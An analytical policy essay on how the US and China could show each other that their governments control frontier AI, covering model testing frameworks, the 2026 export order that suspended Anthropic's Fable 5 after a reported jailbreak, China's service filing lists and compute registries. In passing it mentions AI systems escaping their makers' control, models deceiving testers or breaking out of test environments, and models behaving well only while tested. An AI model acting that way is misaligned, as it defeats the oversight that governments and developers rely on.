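The order gave officials 60 days to turn the voluntary route into a detailed framework. They finished on time, as a White House official confirmed on 3 August without giving details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House discussed the framework with companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details, which left American allies without them too.

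Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. It also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was using. Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. That would be strong evidence of control if Beijing could confirm it, but Allen cites no model that the government has blocked, and the order doesn't give the government power to block one.

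The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of 30 October, the government withheld all 60 pages it had found. The White House does not appear to have published the framework since.

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index of withheld records that came with the refusal. The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. For the legal authority, the government pointed to a seven-page draft of an executive order from May. The other 28 records are messages sent to AI laboratories between 25 June and 17 September, naming trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

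A Chinese analyst can learn more from those dates than from anything the White House has announced about the framework, because they show that officials were already clearing laboratories' partners five weeks before it was ready. The government also said it took the names from confidential customer lists submitted to the White House's cyber office. The index doesn't record whether officials ever removed a customer whom a laboratory wanted to keep. If they approved every name, the messages show only that the laboratories kept the government informed.

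The restriction on Fable 5 came closer to a delay. The Congressional Research Service says the government required Anthropic to suspend access, which is a stronger measure than any in the order. But Beijing can learn little from an improvised decision about what would happen to the next model that did badly in a test.

### The Accord and a bill for compulsory tests

On 29 September, after AI systems had escaped their makers' control in several incidents, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term he now prefers to artificial intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company promises in the one-page document to control its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. An outside auditor will also assess the controls, and a board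 committee at each company will oversee the results.

The Accord is voluntary, and none of these four layers involves a government test. The Associated Press found that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. Even a strict outside audit is evidence of government control only if the company must follow the auditor's recommendations or officials act on the report.

Companies that cooperate on safety may also face antitrust suits in American courts. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, and the Accord commits its signatories to meet regularly to set standards. A Chinese official could reasonably ask whether a limit that rests only on the companies' agreement would survive such suits.

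The American AI Security Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives on 10 November, would supply most of what is missing. Developers would have to give the NSA their most powerful models before first releasing them and again after major changes. The NSA would have 30 days, and perhaps another 30, to look for dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological or radiological weapons. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a developer could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations.

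If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead with the release. This would make a delay beyond the deadline better evidence of government control. Officials could not hold up a model simply by failing to act, so Beijing would know that someone had decided to stop it. The bill is still with House committees, and its effect on Chinese estimates of that control would depend mostly on whether the NSA ever told a large company to wait.

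### Chinese assessments before launch

Chinese law already places duties on AI companies that regulators can enforce. Poe Zhao, an analyst who founded Hello China Tech, told The Indian Express that these duties apply only to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. Such a company may have to complete a security assessment and a filing before launch. Afterwards it must control content, protect users and label AI-generated material. The binding rules, the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, also let regulators inspect training data and algorithms.

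This gives Beijing more legal authority over a launch than Washington has claimed. If the Hangzhou start-up wanted to offer its hacking model through a public app, regulators would know which company to deal with and could set conditions before anyone used the app. They could also examine how the company trained the model.

But the duty may not apply if the start-up only publishes the model's parameters, because, as Zhao explains, this may not clearly count as providing a service to the public. The rules are therefore weakest for this kind of release, where a delay matters most. The American framework may have the same gap, because Allen describes it as covering certain models whose developers do not release their code. A company could also use a dangerous model internally without offering it to the public.

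American analysts would find it hard to interpret a delay even if they noticed one. Chinese regulators also care about what chatbots say, so they might delay a service because of its answers about politics. Such a delay would show that the company obeys the regulator, but not whether the regulator could recognise a model that is good at hacking.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 deals with risks closer to the ones Americans worry about. TC260, a national technical committee on cybersecurity standards, wrote it as guidance for developers. It covers models that improve themselves, deceive the people testing them or break out of test environments, and it asks developers to check safety during training. On 1 September 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China also called for vigilance about frontier models bypassing the controlled environments meant to contain them.

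The guidance is good evidence that Chinese officials take loss of control seriously, but weak evidence that they can do much about it, because developers can legally ignore the guidance. In particular, it gives independent evaluators no legal right to monitor a model during training.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who must submit a model? | Nobody, though developers may volunteer | Companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China |
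| When? | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get it | Before launch for some assessments, with later inspections possible |
| To whom? | Security agencies under the order, or CAISI under its own agreements | Mainly the CAC |
| Can officials stop the release? | Not under the order | They can set conditions on a public service, but their power over published parameters is unclear |
| What can a foreigner see? | The order, but not the framework, the threshold or recent results | The rules and lists of approved services, but little about the tests |

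China has stronger legal authority over testing than the United States, but its testing may not show an American much about whether Beijing knows what its laboratories are building. Both governments mostly wait for a company to submit a model. Dario Amodei has proposed putting an independent evaluator inside each laboratory, with the same access as an employee and the power to test whether a model in training has crossed an agreed danger threshold. The evaluator could learn about a model before the company decided to submit it. Neither country requires this, and the Associated Press notes that American companies can currently limit outside evaluators' access or choose not to use them.

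Even with better access, a dangerous model could pass an honest government test in either country. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who has studied how to test AI agents, told the Associated Press that earlier methods looked only at whether an agent had finished its task. An agent could book the right flight but make a serious mistake along the way, so testers need to examine every step it took. A model that recognises a test and behaves well until it ends would be even harder to catch.

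### Whether publication gives away too much

The White House defends its secrecy by arguing that national-security tests can involve classified information. A spokesperson added that the government would not share even unclassified material with everyone, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. TecnoAndroid reports that the framework is unclassified and only parts of the process, such as the benchmark, are secret. The October letter made the stronger claim that disclosure could do "grave damage to national security".

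Some of this secrecy is reasonable. If officials published the questions in a hacking test, a developer could train a model to pass it, and a foreign spy could work out what the NSA knows how to look for. A detailed report on a dangerous model might teach criminals how to use it. The Congressional Research Service also warns that a government collection of sensitive information about models would attract attackers.

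Beijing doesn't need any of that to judge American control. A notice could state that a company submitted a model on 3 March, that testers found on 30 March that it exceeded the hacking threshold, and that the company would hold it back until June. Chinese officials would then know what the US government had ordered and could watch whether the company obeyed. CAISI published much more until June 2026. The index in the Protect Democracy case gave the dates and general subject of secret messages without naming the laboratories that received them.

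Even a short notice has risks. Thieves would learn from it which laboratory had a model worth stealing, and Beijing would learn roughly how far that laboratory had got. Leaving out the company's name might not hide much, because there are so few frontier developers. The government could reduce these risks by waiting to publish until software owners had repaired the flaws, or by informing Beijing privately. Waiting would delay Beijing's evidence, but a few months' delay does not matter much because Beijing will revise its estimate of the government's control over its firms for years.

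A notice with so little in it would also be easier to stage. Officials could agree with a company to announce the delay of a model that wasn't ready. Sworn confirmation from the company would make the notice more credible, and so would evidence that customers had already paid for access. On the day of the decision, the government could also publish a digital fingerprint of the full test report, a short code computed from the text. If it later showed Beijing the report, Chinese experts could recompute the code and confirm that nobody had changed the text. This would rule out a justification written after the decision, like the one in the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, but it would not prove that the report was true.

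The last worry is that publishing test outcomes would reveal the government's weakness. If American testers found a model dangerous under the present order, they could honestly report only that they had asked the company to wait. If the company refused, Beijing would learn that the company had ignored the government and that officials had no power under the order to stop the release. Washington would therefore gain more from publishing outcomes if Congress first gave it the power to delay a release.

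## Published decisions to permit or refuse a model

If testers find that a model is dangerous, someone in government has to decide whether the company may release it. If the government publishes that decision, its rival can compare what officials ordered with what the company did. The United States made one major decision of this kind in June 2026, mostly through private letters. China publishes hundreds of approvals but no refusals.

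A rival learns more from a refusal than from an approval, because a government with no power over its firms can approve everything they make. In the earlier example, a government with strong control delayed one model in ten, and one with weak control delayed one in a hundred. An approval then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.99, or about 0.91, so it hardly changes the rival's estimate, while a delay has a ratio of 10. About 24 approvals in a row would cancel the effect of one delay.

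A condition works like a partial refusal. The government might let a company release a model only to approved customers, or only after fixing a flaw. The rival can learn from such a condition if it burdens the company and outsiders can check that the company complies. The rival can't learn from a condition that the company "act responsibly", because it places no real burden on the company and outsiders can't check it.

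A useful notice would give the testers' finding, the condition and the date. It would also name the model, so that the rival knows which product to watch, and cite the legal rule, so that the rival can judge whether officials could use it again. Some months later, the government should report whether the company complied. This is what the rival most wants to know, but officials are likely to forget to report it.

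### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public and had filters to block dangerous requests, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and officials had not objected.

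Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that on Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to warn him that users could jailbreak the models (get past their safeguards). At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. For about 24 hours, Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, according to a Politico report summarised in NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*.

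They failed, but the two sides disagree about why. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, wrote that officials asked Dario Amodei to fix the model or withdraw it and that he refused. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and would not give details of the threat.

Lutnick's order arrived by letter at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even one who was in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Bloomberg reported that the letter threatened the company with criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. This gave officials the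 complete shutdown they had demanded at lunchtime. Users lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

On 26 June, Lutnick partly relented. In a second letter, he allowed listed organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence. He also exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff. About 100 American organisations got access, but Fable 5 remained under control. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

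The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Restrictions on Mythos 5 remained for organisations outside the United States, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. It had also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help with testing, and computing capacity for research.

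### What the order shows about American control

The company apparently turned down a request from the US government, but it obeyed a formal order within hours. No other American case comes as close to the evidence a rival would want. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, by contrast, the company never gave in.

This episode would have been very hard to stage. Anthropic condemned the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the evening the order arrived, but complied anyway. It lost its best product for 19 days and cut off some of its own researchers. However, Anthropic said in the same statement that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair legal process. A company that rejected this power on principle might have resisted for longer.

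The shutdown also hurt the United States. Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, writes that foreign governments and businesses learned that Washington can cut off American AI without warning. This helps Chinese developers that publish their models' parameters, because no American official can recall those models. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, made a similar point four days after the shutdown and said that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI might benefit. A Chinese analyst who suspected that the shutdown was staged would have to explain why Washington would stage something that sent customers to Chinese companies.

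Anyone with an account could see that Fable 5 was gone, but the government has not published a finding that explains the order. It gave Anthropic its evidence verbally. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration of an attack as Fable 5. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions that defenders normally ask. If she is right, the government stopped the most capable public model in the world over a minor flaw.

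Government testers had examined Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, yet officials acted only after companies phoned them. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the government based the order on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. Without a published evaluation, a rival has little reason to believe his account over the press reports. The order is therefore good evidence that Washington can stop a model it has heard about, but only weak evidence that officials would have recognised the danger themselves.

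The choice of company also weakens the evidence, because Anthropic was already unpopular with the administration. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and one official told Axios that Anthropic had "screwed us". The company seems to have recognized that the dispute was partly personal, because its co-founder Tom Brown led the negotiations instead of Amodei, according to International Business Times UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out*. An official said that no other model had reached Mythos's level, which may have been a good reason to single it out, but outsiders can't easily check this.

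OpenAI's compliance is some evidence that other companies would obey too. On 26 June it released its GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of partners because the government had asked it to, though it warned against making such reviews permanent. OpenAI had just watched the government shut down a competitor, so it may have complied because of that first order. It also received only a request, and a formal order against its wishes would have been better evidence that Washington does not spare companies it likes.

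Whether the government could repeat the order depends partly on novel law. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company privately that it needs a licence. He relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technology, and on a rule against exports that might help the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

The difficulty is that people who use Fable 5 never receive the model; they send questions to Anthropic's computers and get answers back. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the rule on military intelligence covers specified countries, while the order covered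 every foreign national. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which would have been unnecessary if the department clearly had this power already.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the order has at least a plausible legal framework, unlike the Pentagon's attempt to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. One argument for the order is that a model's answers could themselves be controlled technology if they help someone build a cyber weapon. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada challenged the order in court on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls a week later. The quick settlement spared the government an early ruling that might have gone against it, but left Beijing unsure whether the next company to challenge an order could win.

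Companies may obey without waiting for a court to rule. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route in Trump's executive order of 2 June. A developer that declines that route has to consider that it may then receive an export letter. According to sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials had warned Anthropic that its release would be the order's first test case. If so, the first test of the voluntary system ended in export controls.

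The end of the episode is the hardest part for a rival to interpret, because a government would have lifted the controls whether it had got what it wanted or had given in to complaints from investors and allies. Anthropic's new filter and its promises suggest that Washington gained something. According to a *Financial Times* report cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), Lutnick wrote in his letter that the controls were lifted because the company had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks". That commitment is too vague for an outsider to check.

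The filter is easier to check. Users see a notice when Fable 5 blocks a request and passes it to an older model, and Anthropic admits that the filter now blocks harmless coding work more often. A published condition requiring the filter would have let Beijing compare the order with what users saw.

### How Chinese writers read the order

No detailed Chinese government assessment of the order appears to be public. A few experts and journalists wrote about it, but most focused on American motives or the market. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), which Yao Xu and Guo Borui wrote three days after the shutdown, concentrates on Anthropic. Yao and Guo argue that Amodei's calls for regulation serve the company's commercial interests and its wish to repair relations with Trump. They also argue that the order showed the state can still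 badly hurt a company that ties itself to national strategy.

Yao and Guo assume that Washington could make Anthropic obey. That assumption is useful to an American official who wants Beijing to believe that Washington controls its AI firms. Their account also bears on the problem of favoured firms, because they think Anthropic was trying to move closer to the administration and got no exemption for it. But they do not discuss whether the order would survive a court challenge, or whether Washington would do the same to a company it favoured.

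*Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), an opinion article in the state-owned *China Daily*, described Washington's "tightening grip" on frontier AI, compared the order to Cold War tactics, and called such controls naive and futile. *The U.S. government prohibits foreigners from using Fable 5* (Xiong, 2026), a Tencent news report, treated the affair as a rare confrontation between the government and a company. In Hong Kong, *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (South China Morning Post, 2026) described an opportunity for Chinese rivals.

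These articles are a small sample, and the officials who would advise Xi may think differently. But the articles fit the Cairo Review's prediction that Beijing would see the order as more about national security than safety. The order encouraged that reading because it barred foreigners but not Americans. If the Commerce Department had suspended Fable 5 for everyone on safety grounds, Chinese readers could more easily have imagined Washington doing the same under a joint limit.

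### Why American export decisions stay secret

American export law makes it hard to use licences as public evidence. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the Commerce Department to withhold licence applications and decisions from the public unless the commerce secretary determines that releasing them is in the national interest. This is mainly meant to protect companies, since an application can reveal a customer's name, the price and technical details of the product.

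An "is informed" letter is even less visible, because only one company receives it. Kessler told Congress that these letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. Fewer officials therefore have to explain their reasoning, even within the government. Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the administration was increasingly making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone.

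The June order became public because Anthropic announced it the same evening and Bloomberg published the letter four days later. A company that preferred to keep the order quiet could have blamed a technical fault, and Beijing might never have known that the government was involved.

The Commerce Department publishes one kind of refusal, a blacklist of foreign companies and other bodies that Americans may not supply without a licence. As of July 2026, the department had added nobody to it since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to Center for Strategic and International Studies figures reported by S&P Global. The blacklist mostly covers foreigners, so it shows little about the government's control over American AI laboratories.

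The secretary could use the national-interest exception to publish a short decision that omits the company's secrets. Mayer Brown suggests a broader remedy: publishing the technical features that make a model subject to control, using an existing category for new technologies. Every developer would then face the same rule, and a rival could see which companies the rule should cover. Just Security calls on the department to explain the threat behind the June order and what a company must do to remove it. Maldonado also wants written notice and a right of appeal. If a company lost such an appeal and then obeyed, Beijing would have better evidence of government control than any private settlement could provide.

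### New York's register

New York's RAISE Act, a state law, is one binding American rule. It requires developers of frontier models to register from November 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News and Mondaq. Registration identifies developers to the state but does not give it the power to approve each model, so a company's registration is weak evidence that anyone could stop a release.

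Anthropic supported the Act, as Yao and Guo point out, so its compliance is weak evidence that the government can control it. A developer that refused to register and later gave way would be stronger evidence. Even then, Beijing would learn only about the authority of New York, which will not be negotiating joint guardrails with China.

The relationship between New York and Washington adds another doubt. Trump has issued executive orders to limit what state lawmakers can do about AI, according to Slaughter and May. If he overrode the RAISE Act, a Chinese analyst might conclude that the federal government had more authority than expected but had used it to free companies from a duty.

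### China's lists of approved services

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has published far more decisions than Washington. The CAC's national list records the pre-launch filings of companies whose public services run on their own models. The CAC announced that 302 services had completed the filing by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. The total reached 346 by the end of March 2025 and has continued to grow. Provincial offices keep separate registers of applications that use a model already on the national list, with 105 entries by the end of 2024.

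An entry gives the name of the model or service, the company that filed it, its province, a filing number and the date. An American analyst can see from this that a particular company dealt with the regulator. Companies must also display the model's name and filing number in their products, so a foreigner can look for popular services that never went through the process. If many large companies ignored the rule for months without consequence, the list would become evidence of weak control.

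The table compares an entry with the June order.

| What a rival would want to know | The American order of June 2026 | An entry on the CAC's list |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The model or service, and the company |
| Rule | Two export-control provisions, known from press reports of the letter | Published rules on generative AI services |
| Finding | Nothing specific | Nothing except that the service passed |
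| Condition | A licence for any foreign user, later with a private list of exemptions | None |
| Date | 12, 26 and 30 June | The date of the filing |
| Later compliance | Easy to see, because Fable 5 disappeared | Nothing |

The list includes no refusals, which are the decisions that would change an American estimate most. A service may be missing because the CAC rejected it or is still examining it, or because the company withdrew its application or never made one. An analyst could look for a long gap between a model's publication and its service's appearance on the list, but the laboratory may have applied late.

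Several hundred approvals, like a long run of passed tests, could mean that the CAC approves everything or that it quietly sends applications back for changes. The CAC could help an American analyst tell which by publishing a yearly count of rejected and returned applications, with general reasons but no company names.

An American analyst would learn little about hacking or biological weapons from even a complete record of refusals, because the CAC mostly assesses the content a service shows its users. Many entries on the present list are for modest products, such as customer-service tools, which are irrelevant to a limit on frontier models. A published decision to refuse a leading laboratory's model because it was too good at hacking would be more useful to the analyst than the whole present list.

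The list also covers models too late, because a laboratory may finish training a model months before it files. An entry does not show how many chips the laboratory used, where they were or whether the government knew about the training run at the time.

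## Registries of AI chips and data centres

Large clusters of AI chips are easier to find than the models that companies train on them. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a few chips can run it. A government that knows where the large clusters are has a chance of stopping a dangerous model before anyone can copy it.

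A compute registry is a government's record of these clusters. If the Hangzhou start-up trained its hacking model on 20,000 chips in Inner Mongolia, an accurate Chinese registry would tell officials where the chips were and whom to call. Each field in a registry supports a different part of control:

| Field | What officials can do with it | Part of control |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Send someone to look | Knowledge, and reach if obscure sites are there too |
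| Owner and operator | Address an order to the right company | Legal authority |
| Number and type of chips | Estimate how large a model the site could train | Knowledge |
| Power supply | Check the declared number of chips, or cut off the electricity | Knowledge and compliance |
| Large training runs, current and planned | Tell the company to stop before it has a finished model | Knowledge, and compliance if the company obeys |

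A government whose AI firms disobey it could still use building permits and electricity bills to list their data centres. It would have much more trouble listing training runs, because often only the company knows about them. An accurate list of training runs is therefore better evidence of control than an accurate list of data centres, but it is also harder for a rival to check.

How much a registry shows a rival depends on who can read it. If only the government can, the registry may strengthen its control, but the rival learns little except through spies. If the government publishes it, journalists, competitors and former employees can point out missing sites, though thieves can read it too. The government could instead share it only with the rival. Barnett suggests that the United States and China tell each other where their major AI data centres are and what their unreleased models can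 do. He wants this to prepare for verifying a later agreement and to help each side judge how close the other is to dangerous AI. The list would also be evidence of control if the rival could check it.

Malaysia is planning a registry partly to satisfy American officials, who suspect that companies use Malaysian data centres to get American chips to Chinese users. On 12 November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said a new law would make data centres disclose their electricity use and how many AI chips they import. According to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), American officials who wanted confirmation could "always check with the government".

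Later that month Johari admitted that his ministry did not yet have details of the data centres' Chinese customers, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). An analyst told the paper that operators had never had to disclose these details and that most had signed confidentiality agreements. Some operators only rent out space and power, so they may not know who uses the chips in their buildings.

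### American reporting rules

The United States came close to having a compute registry. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to require anyone with a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. In January 2024, the department sent a compulsory survey to companies it thought were developing powerful models. That September, it proposed requiring regular reports in a Federal Register notice (2024).

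Under this proposal, companies would have reported every quarter on any training run of more than 10²⁶ calculations, and on any cluster with fast internal connections that could in theory do more than 10²⁰ calculations a second. A cluster at that second threshold would need at least a million seconds, or about 12 days, to finish a training run of 10²⁶ calculations. Companies would also have declared their plans for the next six months, so officials could have heard about a training run before it began. Officials would then have sent the company questions, which it would have had to answer within 30 days.

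The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, so a small office could have kept track of them all. Officials could also have checked what companies told them, because the rule relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government inspect premises and take sworn testimony. But the Act forbids the government to disclose such information unless the president decides that keeping it secret would harm national defence, so Beijing would have known that the registry existed without seeing its contents.

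Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. His administration said it was removing "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on AI companies, according to Davis Polk's *Trump administration signals support for domestic AI development*. The Commerce Department had not finalised the proposed rule, and a general freeze on new regulations stopped it. The freeze also stopped a rule that would have required American cloud companies to report foreigners who trained large models on their computers, according to ARI's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?*

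This is the usual weakness of an instalment cost. If Biden's order had made a Chinese analyst more confident of American control, the analyst would have had to reconsider when a single signature revoked the order.

No federal rule appears to have replaced the duty to report large clusters and training runs. The closest thing to a national register is a survey of electricity use. In March 2026 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, began voluntary trials with 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. Its questions covered power, cooling, the site and the servers, according to Rigzone's *EIA Launches Pilot Studies to Assess Data Center Energy Demand* (2026). On 27 November it proposed an annual survey of all data centres of at least 1 megawatt, with about 1,400 respondents, as Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data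 Center Energy Survey* (2026) reported. The survey would help officials find sites, but they are unlikely to learn from it what a company is training.

A bill in the House of Representatives would require AI data centres above 50 megawatts to report their environmental effects every year, and the government would publish the reports except for confidential business information, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Although the bill's sponsors are concerned with pollution, not China, Beijing could use the reports to check a fuller registry.

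The United States now requires more reporting on American chips sent abroad. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Shipments to American companies there are exempt, but the exporter must report them every month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

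The same rule requires a licence to supply any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China. At the 16-bit precision common in AI training, that amount is about 1/130 of the cluster size in the 2024 proposal. Chip suppliers must therefore find out about Chinese operations abroad that are much smaller than the American clusters Biden's officials wanted to register.

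### What Beijing records

Chinese officials probably know a good deal about the country's large computing centres. In 2022 Beijing approved eight national hubs for data centres, and SASAC supervises the state-owned companies that own many of the sites. Companies that wanted Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 had to tell officials how many they wanted and why. Beijing could assemble much of a registry from records like these.

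It would probably have more trouble with private laboratories that use smuggled chips. A company with such chips has a reason to keep quiet about them, because Beijing has told companies to avoid some Nvidia products.

China's industry ministry announces national totals of computing power, but China does not appear to publish a list of AI clusters, their owners and their chips. The totals do little to help an American analyst test what Beijing knows, because an analyst who has found a cluster in Inner Mongolia can't tell whether the ministry counted it.

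### How a rival could check the entries

A rival could start with satellite images. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests adding infrared images and inspecting any site that looks suspicious. A new AI campus with its own electrical substation is hard to hide, but a photograph of the roof does not show whether the building contains AI chips or ordinary servers. A company could also try to hide chips in unusual places, such as the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) points out that nobody had seriously investigated whether a rival could detect a cluster there.

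Electricity use gives a rough idea of a site's size. A Harvard-led study estimated that 403 American data centres use about 82 terawatt-hours a year, according to Fortune's *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon's electricity use* (2026). That is an average of about 23 megawatts each. The researchers made this estimate without a national register, so a foreign intelligence service could presumably do at least as well.

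But electricity use doesn't reveal the number of chips, because different chips use different amounts of power and companies don't run them all the time. It is even less useful when ordinary computers share the building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore proposes keeping other computers out of AI data centres. Grid records can also miss sites that generate their own power. The Institute for Energy Research's *Despite Hype, the Top 10 Data Center States Averaged 14.46¢ Per Kwh* cites a count of at least 46 such data centres, with a combined capacity of 56 gigawatts. Much of that capacity must still be unbuilt, since it is about six times the average power use of all the sites in the Harvard-led study.

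Sales records are a better check on the number of chips, because a few factories make nearly all the advanced ones. If manufacturers had delivered a million chips to American companies and the registry accounted for only 700,000, Beijing could ask about the other 300,000. The gap might be innocent, because a company can own chips it isn't using, like the H200s that were waiting in Hong Kong in November.

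The US government has an advantage in tracking chips because Nvidia is an American company. Congress may add to this advantage by requiring exported chips to report their location. A House committee has passed the measure, and it is now in the Senate's defence bill, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2026). Neither Nvidia's records nor this measure would cover chips made in China. Smuggled chips are also hard to track because smugglers leave few records.

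Inspectors inside a data centre could count the chips and compare their serial numbers with the registry. They could also check the building's design for hidden rooms, a method that Baker and colleagues borrow from nuclear inspections. But inspectors who visit only declared sites will not find undeclared ones, which is also true of inspections of chemical plants. Military bases are a particular problem. Barnett points out that a government might register every chip it has and still be unable to prove this to a rival that can't enter its bases.

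A registry of domestic sites also misses computers that companies rent abroad. In the mid-2020s, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best American chips but could apparently rent time on them in Malaysia, Singapore and other nearby countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The November rule requires chip exporters to keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers' ownership, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The American government may soon know more than the Chinese government about where some Chinese companies rent computing power.

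If Beijing's registry included rented clusters that Washington had found independently, that would be good evidence that Beijing could keep track of its companies abroad. But Beijing has a strong reason to leave these clusters out, because the companies could lose access to them if Beijing told Washington about them. So if the clusters were missing from the registry, Washington couldn't conclude that Beijing didn't know about them.

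Small, scattered sites will probably become a bigger problem for registries, because developers are learning to split one training run between distant clusters, each of which might be too small to register. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblowers, and records that track each chip from the factory, could still help.

Developers also keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would take about 10²⁵ in two years, well below the threshold that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024. A registry with a fixed threshold would gradually miss more dangerous training runs, even if every company reported honestly.

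### What ten known sites can tell a rival

In a hypothetical case, Washington gives Beijing a registry of 40 American sites. Chinese intelligence already knows of 10 sites from its own sources, and all 10 are on the list. To judge how strongly this suggests that the registry is complete, Beijing has to estimate how often an incomplete registry would also list all 10.

Suppose the registry leaves out 20 per cent of American sites. Suppose also that Washington is equally likely to omit any site, and that Chinese intelligence is equally likely to know of any site. Each known site then has a 0.8 chance of being on the list, and the chance that all 10 are on it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. (With 40 sites listed and 10 left out, the exact figure is about 8 per cent, because Chinese intelligence can't count the same site twice.)

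A complete registry would always pass this test. The likelihood ratio in favour of a complete registry, compared with one that leaves out a fifth of the sites, is therefore 1/0.107, or about 9. The result is less impressive when the gaps are smaller:

| Share of sites left out | Chance that all 10 known sites appear | Likelihood ratio in favour of a complete registry |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 1.7 |
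| 10% | 35% | 2.9 |
| 20% | 11% | 9.3 |
| 30% | 3% | 35 |

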